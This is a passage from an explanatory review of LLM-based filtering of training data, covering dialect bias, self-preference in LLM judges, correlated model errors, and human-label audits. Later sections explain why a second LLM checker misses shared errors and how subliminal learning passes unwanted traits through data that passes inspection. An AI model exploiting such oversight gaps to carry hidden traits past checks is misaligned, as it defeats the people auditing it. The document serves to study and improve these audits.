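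The direction of the bias can also change with the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that the same list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that keeps text resembling pages shared on Reddit removed 33.1% of the mentions of women and 44.6% of the mentions of men. If the two filters acted independently, a pipeline that used both would lose a larger share of the mentions of men, because the second filter removes much more text. Builders therefore need to audit the whole pipeline as well as each step.

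Other recent experiments test how LLMs respond to different dialects and languages, but not how they filter data. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compares the adjectives that ten models associate with speakers of different varieties of English in decisions about housing. All ten penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin relative to standard American English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that LLM judges consistently did better in European languages than in African ones.

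Models may also understand some dialects less well. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrites questions that three models had answered correctly in standard American English into other varieties of English. In Indian English, the models got between 9% and 19% of the MMLU questions wrong. Some of that loss would occur with any rewording, because the test uses only questions the models had already got right. Still, a model that misreads a page could easily underrate it. These results are good reason to suspect an LLM filter of dialect bias, but they don't measure how many good pages it would remove.

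### Unequal removal and unequal error

Most of this evidence concerns how much text a filter removes from each group, or how it scores that text. A higher removal rate doesn't by itself prove the filter makes more mistakes, because the groups' texts may differ in quality under the stated criterion. For example, a postdoctoral fellow's page probably requires more expertise to understand than a page about quilting.

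In the opening example, the filter removes 45% of the dialect documents and 12% of the others. The dialect rate is higher because the filter wrongly removes 40% of the good dialect documents. Suppose instead that it wrongly removed only 3% of good documents in both groups, but 48% of the dialect documents were bad. It would still remove 45% of all dialect documents, so we can only distinguish the two cases by using human labels within each group.

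Even a filter that makes no mistakes could leave the training data with almost no writing in a dialect. A builder who wants to prevent that would need to change the criterion or find better sources, since making the filter more accurate wouldn't help.

Human labels can also hide the problem if the annotators share the filter's bias. Suppose outsiders label the 18,000 good dialect documents and wrongly agree with half of the filter's 7,200 mistaken removals. They would count only 14,400 good documents, 3,600 of them removed, and report a wrongful-removal rate of 25% instead of 40%. This could happen in practice. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which conservative white annotators tended to rate African American dialects as more toxic, and a popular toxicity detector gave similar ratings.

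Annotators who speak the dialect are more likely to recognise an ordinary phrase or a joke. But they don't always agree with each other, as the kappas for appropriateness and stereotyping show. The builder should therefore report how much the wrongful-removal rate varies between annotators.

### Auditing a filter by group

The audit has to start with the unfiltered data, because a group that the filter has nearly eliminated will be hard to find afterwards. The builder also needs a way to assign documents to groups. For regions, *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels to FineWeb based on web addresses. Self-descriptions can cover more sites where they exist. Lucy and colleagues used them to find a country for 63% of their websites, compared with 10% using country-specific address endings such as .uk. For dialects, a classifier can suggest candidates, but speakers should confirm them because the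 classifier may mistake other text, such as lists of rappers' names, for dialect.

The builder then draws a separate sample from each group and has people label it without seeing the filter's decisions. With 400 documents per group, the opening example would give roughly these results:

| Group | Good documents in sample | Wrongly removed | Wrongful-removal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
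| Standard English | 360 | 11 | 3% (2% to 5%) |
| Minority dialect | 360 | 144 | 40% (35% to 45%) |

Eight hundred labels can reveal a difference that a random sample of the same size would leave very uncertain. But an audit of dozens of groups will find some differences by chance, so the builder should correct for the number of comparisons or check surprising results on new documents.

A second test uses matched texts, which have the same content but differ in dialect. Suppose speakers of the dialect write 1,000 documents in both versions, and the filter gives these results:

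| | Removes standard version | Keeps standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Removes dialect version | 150 | 120 |
| Keeps dialect version | 20 | 710 |

Only the 140 pairs in which the filter kept one version and removed the other matter here. If dialect made no difference, each dialect's version would be kept in about 70 of them, and a split of 120 to 20 would be extremely unlikely. As long as dialect is not part of the criterion, both versions should get the same decision, so the test shows bias even if nobody judges whether the documents are good. Human labels are still needed to establish which decision was wrong in each pair.

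*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides data for such a test. It pairs real tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by Gemini 3 Flash, and three native speakers checked the quality of the pairs. But tweets are much shorter than most web pages, and the paired versions differ in authorship as well as dialect, since only the standard versions were written by a model.

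That second difference could matter a lot. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an LLM rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The rewriting raised the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two similar classifiers by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents rose from a score of 2 or below to pass the cut-off of 3. That is a large effect for FineWeb-Edu's filter, which keeps fewer than one page in ten.

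Some of the rewritten pages may have been better, perhaps because the model tidied up a confusing layout. Whatever the reason, if an audit compares original dialect texts with a model's standard versions, the effect of rewriting could look like bias against the dialect. To separate the two effects, the builder can also have the model rewrite each text in its own dialect, then compare the two rewritten versions. Speakers of the dialect should check that both versions keep the original meaning and that the dialect version still sounds natural.

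Matched texts can't replace the labelled samples, because real dialect documents also differ from other documents in subject, length and format. If a filter treats both versions of every matched text alike but wrongly removes 40% of the good dialect documents on the web, the cause is probably one of those differences. For example, a filter that removes song lyrics could discard a large share of the available AAL without responding to its grammar.

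## How a model's own preferences and errors shape what it keeps

A filter that scores text higher after an LLM has rewritten it could fill a dataset with machine-written pages, whether or not they are better. If builders keep only the items whose labels a model can reproduce, they discard correct but difficult items along with the mislabelled ones. Having several models vote doesn't help much if they all get the same items wrong.

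### A preference for machine-written text

In an early experiment, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one written by the model itself and the other by a different model or a person. The models tended to choose their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, their preference for them grew as their recognition improved.

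However, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it prefers its own work. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier experiments. Where the judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. The judges often chose the replacement too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Either cause would let a bad item through a filter, but switching to a filter from another company would help only with self-preference.

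Models may also favour machine-written text in general. For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions, with each pair shown in both orders. People also chose between the human versions and those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written which.

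| Description | Written by | People chose the machine version | LLMs chose the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and small or absent for films. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants.

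The same five models wrote and chose the texts in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), so the data also show whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other models. There was little sign of this. After adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was to the judges overall, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). In other experiments that Żatuchin reviews, judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

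All of these experiments tested how models compare or grade texts, not how they filter a dataset. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting experiment did test data filters, and it also suggests a shared preference. Although Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rewrote the pages and FineWeb-Edu's classifier had learned from a different model, Meta's Llama 3, the classifier gave the rewritten pages higher average scores in all 26 subject areas.

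Part of the problem may lie with the teacher model. Master's students scored 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. That is a large difference on a five-point scale with a cut-off of 3. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. They also give only one average for all the documents, which doesn't show whether people would have scored the rewritten versions higher too.

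Some filters favour machine-written text by design. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the DCLM classifier was trained to rate model-written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations above ordinary web text. It also ranked benchmark questions unusually high, so test questions that have leaked onto the web are more likely to end up in training data.

The web now contains plenty of machine-written text that a filter could favour. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited in August 2026. If a filter kept 20% of those pages and 10% of the rest, the pages with AI text would make up 39% of the pages it kept. Nobody has measured those two rates and, as with dialects, a difference between them wouldn't by itself prove bias.

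### Removing what the model gets wrong

Some filters remove every item whose label a model disputes, including those where the label is right and the model is wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The model answers 98% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly.

| Questions | Total | Removed | Kept |
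|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 7,600 | 152 | 7,448 |
| Easy, wrong label | 400 | 392 | 8 |
| Hard, correct label | 1,900 | 760 | 1,140 |
| Hard, wrong label | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,364 | 8,636 |

The filter removes 90% of the mislabelled questions, and the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.6%. But two-thirds of the questions it removes are correctly labelled. It removes 40% of the correctly labelled hard questions and only 2% of the easy ones, so the dataset becomes easier. Most of the wrong labels that remain are on hard questions, where the model made the same mistake as the annotator.

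If the dataset is a benchmark, the model would now score 100% on it, even though it answers only 90% of the original questions correctly. Other models that make similar mistakes would also gain an unfair advantage.

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of filter on 34 Chinese datasets. Three commercial LLMs answered each item, and the researchers kept every item whose label matched the majority answer. They recognised that relying on LLMs alone could distort the data, so they sampled 500 of the mismatched items and asked a person whether each original label was correct, wrong or ambiguous. If more than half of a dataset's sampled labels were correct, they used clustering to select 20% of the items, had people verify the labels, and put the correctly labelled items back.

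In the example, 67% of the removed questions have correct labels, so this rule would apply. If the selected 20% were typical, people would restore about 150 of the 760 good hard questions. But if 10% of the original labels had been wrong instead of 5%, only 49% of the removed questions would have correct labels. The rule would then not apply and people would restore nothing, although the filter would still have removed 40% of the good hard questions.

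A builder could improve on this by having experts answer a sample of the removed items and restoring more of the kinds the model most often gets wrong. That still wouldn't find wrong labels among the kept items. Shi and colleagues describe human review only for mismatches, so a wrong label that the models reproduced would have stayed in the data.

### Voting with shared errors

If five models are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 5.8%. If the five always give the same answers, the vote is wrong on 20%. *Multi-News+* ran one model five times, which is closer to the second case because repetition removes random variation but not consistent mistakes.

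Different models share some errors but not all. Suppose every model gets the same 10% of items wrong, and each also makes independent mistakes on about 11% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on about 20% of all items, while a majority vote of five models is wrong on about 11%. Adding more models can't bring that below 10%.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first collection and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

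Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is counted as making the same mistake, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are.

For a keep-or-remove filter, two models that are both wrong about an item always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* models with an average error correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is:

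*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. A builder who reviewed only the pairs on which the models disagreed would have missed all 29 errors. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so unanimous verdicts may be more reliable on ordinary data. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

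In several tests, a vote among models did no better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct.

| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
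| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury*, best jury of three | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the researchers needed correct answers to identify the best model. A builder without human labels might choose a worse model, and voting would then offer some protection. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone couldn't show which.

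### Why a second LLM can't replace the human check

A builder might use one LLM as the filter and another to check its decisions. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad items that each model wrongly accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between those errors. The share of bad items that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 bad documents, and two models each accept 200 of them. If their errors are independent, both models accept 40 of the same documents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 98, so the second model accepts nearly half of the bad documents that the first one accepted. The builder would have no way to tell these 98 documents from good ones that both models accepted.

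Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test whether pairing models from different families helps. They had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written answers instead of probes, up to 37% of the statements that a pair accepted were false.

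Using an LLM's answers as reference labels creates a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. An LLM checker would probably also overrate a filter that resembles it.

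Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A better model can still make a better filter, but a second model may then be less useful for checking it. If each model accepted only 5% of the bad documents instead of 20%, and the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.6, 31 of the 1,000 would get past both models instead of 98. But the second model would overlook 62% of the first one's misses, up from 49%.

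Software can find some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of contradictory statements, such as one saying that 61 is less than 72 and another saying that it is greater. If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. A builder could similarly test a filter by giving it the same question with two incompatible answers. But this method misses every case in which the models accept the false statement and reject the true one. The researchers also trained detectors to find shared errors from the models' activations. The detectors' ROC-AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.82 on familiar data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

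### When filtered data train the next filter

Developers may train new models on filtered text and then use those models to filter more text. If each filter passes its preferences on to the next, the data could move further from human judgement with every generation. The evidence covers only some steps in this process.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Classifiers give pages higher scores after an LLM rewrites them | Demonstrated on 100,000 web pages |
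| Filters therefore keep a larger share of machine-written web pages | Inferred |
| Judges favour models trained on data from the same or a related LLM | Demonstrated when judging answers |
| Repeated training on filtered model output moves a model towards the filter's errors | Proved for a simple statistical model, with supporting experiments on small models |
| Successive web filters become more biased | Inferred |

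The third row comes from *Preference Leakage* (2025), and the fourth from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studies a repeated process in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model trains again on the accepted items. In the mathematical version, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts only data close to it. At first, this removes noise and the model can improve. Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges on the verifier's, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not the final estimate.

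In one experiment by Yi and colleagues, a model that had learned to draw digits from only 500 real images trained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds. By the end, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. A good filter can therefore improve a model substantially before the filter's errors start to matter. Yi and colleagues kept the same verifier throughout and added no new human data, whereas people who build web datasets collect new pages and change their filters.

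In the earlier calculation, a filter that kept machine-written pages at twice the rate of other pages raised their share from 24% to 39%. If the next dataset builder applied an equally biased filter to the same web, the share would again be 39%. It would rise further only if the filter's bias grew or the web contained more machine-written text.

It is also unclear whether training on machine-written text strengthens a model's bias toward its own writing. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models initially preferred their own summaries. Fine-tuning on human-written data reduced this preference most, which suggests that filtering out human writing could remove a useful corrective. But fine-tuning on machine-written data also reduced it, so the results don't fit a simple account in which the bias grows with each generation.

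### Testing a filter for these effects

To test whether a filter favours machine-written text, a builder can have several LLMs, including the one behind the filter, rewrite human-written documents without changing the content. People judge all the versions without knowing who wrote them. If the filter keeps machine versions more often than human ones among documents that people rated equally good, it is biased. Switching to another model may help if the filter favours only its own model's versions, but probably won't if it favours those of all the LLMs.

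Adding models to this test helps more than adding documents. Żatuchin calculates that a test with five models and 3,000 comparisons for each pairing of writer and judge would have an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point preference for a model's own text. A test with eight models would have an 86% chance with 200 comparisons per pairing.

To look for shared errors, the builder can run two filters from different families on the same data and have people check a random sample from each combination of verdicts, without seeing those verdicts. Suppose the results for 100,000 documents are:

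| Verdicts | Documents | Checked | Bad in sample | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 8,000 | 300 | 270 | 7,200 |
| Only A removes | 4,000 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Only B removes | 3,000 | 200 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Both keep | 85,000 | 500 | 10 | 1,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,200 | 460 | 12,100 |

Filter A removes an estimated 9,200 of the 12,100 bad documents, a recall of 76%. If people had checked only the documents on which the filters disagreed, and the builder had assumed the filters were right about the rest, A's recall would have appeared to be 89%.

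The sample also shows that the two filters often miss the same bad documents. Filter A misses 24% of the bad documents and filter B misses 31%, so if their errors were independent, both would miss about 7%. Instead, both miss 14%, an error correlation of 0.34. Most of the uncertainty comes from the documents that both filters kept, where 10 of the 500 sampled were bad. The exact 95% interval for the number of bad documents in that group is about 800 to 3,100, which would put A's recall anywhere between 68% and 82%. Any extra labels should therefore go mostly to that group.

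## Whether agreement with humans predicts more useful data

People build training sets to get a better model, and human judgements of the data are often only a stand-in for that goal. A filter could match those judgements closely and still choose text that does little to improve a model. Builders can test a filter directly by training models on the data it keeps, and the results don't always agree with the human check.

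### The DataComp-LM study

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared filters by training the same kind of model on the text each filter kept. They scored the models on CORE, the average of 22 test scores, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

They also asked whether the filters that agreed best with people produced the best models. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged whether 499 random documents would be good training text, with three people labelling each document. Pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents. They would agree at least half the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most about 0.42.

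AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a text would be useful for training, agreed most closely with the human labels. Its ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranked good documents above bad ones, was about 82%. But a model trained on the data it selected scored about 28.5 on CORE, compared with 27.5 for a model trained without a quality filter. Several simple classifiers based on words and short phrases led to scores above 31. Of these classifiers, the ones with the highest and lowest CORE scores both had a ROC-AUC of about 73%.

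Results on individual tests were no clearer. Models trained on data from filters that agreed more with people tended to do slightly better on StrategyQA and slightly worse on SQuAD, both question-answering tests. Li and colleagues saw no relationship on most of the other tests. Using only the 281 documents on which all annotators agreed didn't make the relationship clearer, so disagreement between annotators can't be the whole explanation.

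### Why the two measures might disagree

The annotators' criterion was vague. The instructions asked them to consider the tests used to evaluate the model, whether a document would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. They gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good document and the timetable of a telephone prayer line as an example of a bad one. People can recognise a clear recipe, but they can't tell how much a model would learn from it after training on a million others. Li and colleagues also suspect that people choose text that is too uniform, though they didn't test this.

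ROC-AUC may also have been the wrong measure of agreement. It covers the whole ranking, but these filters kept only about the top 15% of documents. Suppose people call 50 of 100 documents good, and two filters each keep 15. One filter could keep 15 good documents and the other only 8, yet both could have an ROC-AUC of 73% if the second ranked the remaining documents better. In the human study, only about 75 of the 499 documents would have been in any one filter's top 15%.

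The figures are uncertain too. With 499 documents, each ROC-AUC could be off by about four percentage points, or more if one label was rare. Li and colleagues did little to measure how much results varied between training runs, and in another experiment they described a one-point difference on CORE as within normal variation. AskLLM's small advantage over no filter could therefore be due to chance, but its deficit of more than 2.5 points against the better classifiers is less likely to be.

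The human comparison used models of only one size, with 1.4 billion parameters. This may not be a serious limitation, because scores at this size had a correlation of 0.96 with those of models five times as large when the researchers compared ten ways of preparing data.

A more serious limitation is that nobody trained a model on documents chosen by people, because 499 documents are far too few. Similarity to these annotators' labels didn't predict which filter worked best in this study, but a large, varied collection chosen by people might still make good training data.

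### Removing bad text without imitating good text

Many of the simple classifiers used to filter data learn to distinguish a small reference set that the builder considers good from a sample of ordinary web pages. The builder then keeps the pages that the classifier rates most like the reference set. In *DataComp-LM*, the choice of reference set made a large difference. Models of about 7 billion parameters had a CORE score of 41.0 when the classifier had learned from model-written instructions and simple Reddit explanations, and 35.7 when it had learned from Wikipedia.

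In *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether such a filter works by making the training data more like the reference set. They used models of 350 million parameters and six reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the models' ability to predict the reference text improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. With two sets, the strictest filters left models worse at predicting the reference text than models trained on unfiltered web pages.

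The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. If *h* is how common a kind of text is in the reference set and *w* is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it this score:

score = *h* ÷ (*h* + *w*)

Suppose the two collections contain three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 20% | 2% | 0.91 |
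| General articles | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 20% | 68% | 0.23 |

General articles make up most of the reference set, but they are also common on the web, so they score lower than worked explanations. A filter that keeps the top 2% of web pages keeps only worked explanations. A model trained on those pages gets better at predicting a fifth of the reference set, but its training data includes none of the kinds of text that make up the rest.

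Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided one reference set into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, models got better at predicting the top-scoring groups and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring ones. The top-scoring texts were also closer to the ARC-Easy questions, which explains how benchmark scores could rise while prediction of the whole set got worse. Models trained on data selected by a different method, designed to reproduce the mix of text in the reference set, predicted one set better but had lower benchmark scores.

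The paper concludes that these filters help by removing bad text, not by imitating good text. Its 2026 version, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that filtered web pages can be better training data than the reference set, even when that set is large enough to train on.

The classifiers also learned irrelevant cues. One reference set, OpenOrca, contained shorter texts than the web sample, so its classifier gave short pages higher scores. The bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the ordinary web pages to the reference texts in length. No reference set was best on every test.

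Nait Saada and colleagues didn't compare their filters with human labels, though their results are relevant to such comparisons. A builder might validate a filter by checking that the text it keeps resembles text people admire, but a filter could fail that check and still produce a better model.

### A better result for AskLLM

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026), who developed AskLLM, reached a much more favourable conclusion about it in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They tested 22 ways of choosing text from C4, a collection already cleaned with hand-written rules. They trained every model on the same total amount of text, so a model given a tenth of C4 went through that tenth almost 30 times. The table shows some results for models with 800 million parameters.

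| Training text | MMLU (exam questions) | Question answering | SuperGLUE (language understanding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 40.7 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| A random tenth | 41.8 | 71.5 | 82.3 |
| A tenth chosen for variety | 42.6 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| A tenth chosen by a quality classifier | 40.5 | 65.4 | 83.6 |
| A tenth chosen by AskLLM | 44.2 | 78.2 | 82.5 |

Training on AskLLM's selection gave the best results on exam questions and question answering, but no improvement over the full collection on SuperGLUE. A random tenth of the collection beat the whole by about a point on MMLU, which suggests that gaps of that size mean little. AskLLM's lead of 3.5 points is more convincing. AskLLM also beat the sample chosen for variety, so any diversity lost by using an LLM rater did not cancel the benefit here.

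This result doesn't directly contradict *DataComp-LM*, because the experiments differed in several ways. Sachdeva and colleagues used T5, an older type of model, and fine-tuned it before most of the tests. They also used a different quality classifier, and the *DataComp-LM* results show how much a classifier depends on its reference set. The two studies suggest that an LLM rater can select useful training text, but that its advantage over a filter that needs less compute depends on how the two are compared.

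Sachdeva and colleagues also compared different LLMs as raters. Two of them, Gemma 7B and Flan-T5-XL, ranked 500,000 examples quite differently (their rank correlation was 0.40), but different raters still led to models of similar quality. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest this is because a model's performance is "an aggregate property of the training set". For example, if a collection has a million equally good explanations of fractions, a model could learn the same thing from two entirely different selections of them.

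The same reasoning applies when one of the raters is a person. A filter that often disagrees with people about individual pages might still select equally useful data overall. But the authors treat a rank correlation above 0.8 as a sign that two raters will produce similar models, so very close agreement is somewhat informative.

### Training with and without a filter

In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models for a customer-support system at Airbnb, with and without an LLM filter on the training data. The system finds relevant help documents and drafts a reply, and support staff label both as they work. An LLM then removes labels that seem inconsistent with what the staff told the customer, and examples that don't follow the system's instructions.

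The filter removed 14.3% of the examples used to train the document search and 34.5% of those used to train the model that writes replies. Recall and precision in this table describe the search results, not the filter's removals.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the top 75 results | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Precision in the top 8 results | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 11.2% | 13.1% |
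| Helpfulness score | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Correctness score | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Search recall rose by 3.8 points and citation overlap by 1.9 points. Zhao and colleagues describe the other three measures as statistically unchanged. The filter therefore seems to have helped the search and to have removed a third of the reply model's examples without clear harm.

The comparison is less certain because the recall, precision and citation figures without the filter are identical to those elsewhere in the paper for models trained on an older set of labels. According to the paper, both versions in this test used the same new labels. If the older results were reused by mistake, the gains would partly reflect the newer labels.

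The experiment also doesn't show how many removals were correct. Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between human and LLM reviewers, but this appears to come from eight averages, one for each of four labelling steps under two conditions. Reviewers can have similar averages and still disagree about many individual labels. The document search worked best when its training data included labels that reviewers disputed, while the model that ranked the results did best with undisputed ones.

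In other cases, people and models agree that the data have improved, but the system using the data performs no better. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) compares four versions of a text collection made from speech. Four LLM judges and six human experts ranked the versions in the same order of quality, but the higher-ranked versions didn't make document search more accurate.

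Wrongly removing good text can also matter. *propella-1* (2026) cites earlier research in which standard hand-written rules removed 18% of high-quality text, and models improved when the researchers stopped applying the rules to high-quality documents. Poolside loosened its web filter for a similar reason.

### When the best filter depends on computing power

The best filter can depend on how much computing power is used for training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models, and models given little training, did better with filtered text. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample, measured by how well they predicted text from three other collections.

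The larger models could learn even from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. Such a document still shows which words tend to occur together. Almost any annotator would reject it, which would be the right decision if the data were for a small model.

The researchers estimate that, for a 240-trillion-token crawl, unfiltered text would become better for training than one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations, 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolated this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to help when computing power is limited.

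*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) is more favourable to filters at practical budgets. It found that training up to ten times on strictly filtered data could beat training once on a collection ten times as large. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because the first also allowed repeated training on the unfiltered text.

Annotators label a page good or bad without knowing how large the model will be or how often it will be trained on the page, so their labels can't reflect either factor. Two builders could therefore measure the same precision and recall against the same labels and still need different filters.

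### Traits that pass inspection

A dataset can pass every check on its individual items and still change a model in a way that nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's output could acquire some of the other model's traits, even when the output appeared unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning.

Later experiments confirm that ordinary content filters don't reliably prevent this transfer. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), rules and an LLM judge removed references to a preference for a particular animal, but the preference still spread in all eight new tasks. The paper also presents a method for detecting and preventing the transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect in paraphrases of ordinary text.

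Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the model. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and usually weakened when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Most of the evidence also comes from cases where both models started as the same model, so it is weak evidence about ordinary web text from many sources.

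A human check can miss unwanted traits passed on through model-written data because no individual item is bad. People could label every example correctly and find a residual error rate of zero. Builders who train on such data therefore also need to record which model wrote it, test that model for unwanted traits, and test the new model after training.

### When the human verdict is the target

A better model is the wrong goal for some datasets, such as benchmarks. A benchmark needs clear questions and correct answers, and removing every question that a model gets wrong would raise the model's score without improving the benchmark. A benchmark filter should be judged by whether qualified people agree that the questions it removed were faulty and the ones it kept are sound.

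The same is true of factual labels. If a photograph shows a cat, the correct label is "cat", regardless of how the label affects training. Li and colleagues found that human opinions were little help in choosing web text, but they note that people are widely considered the gold standard for labelling when the task is clear. Experts can still be wrong about a fact, but they can check it, whereas the annotators in that study had to predict which text would be useful for training a model.

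*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also makes an exception for false information. The paper predicts that a model will learn the wrong capital if it often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France. In a small check of web pages on four exam subjects, GPT-5 mini found at least 12 times as many documents supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. Large web collections may therefore contain enough correct text to outweigh many errors, but a small fine-tuning set with a consistently wrong label does not.

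The builder has even less reason to rely on model performance when the filtering criteria are legal. If the law or a contract forbids using someone's medical records, leaving even one in the data is a violation, whether or not it changes the model's test scores. The builder needs trained reviewers to estimate how many forbidden documents remain.

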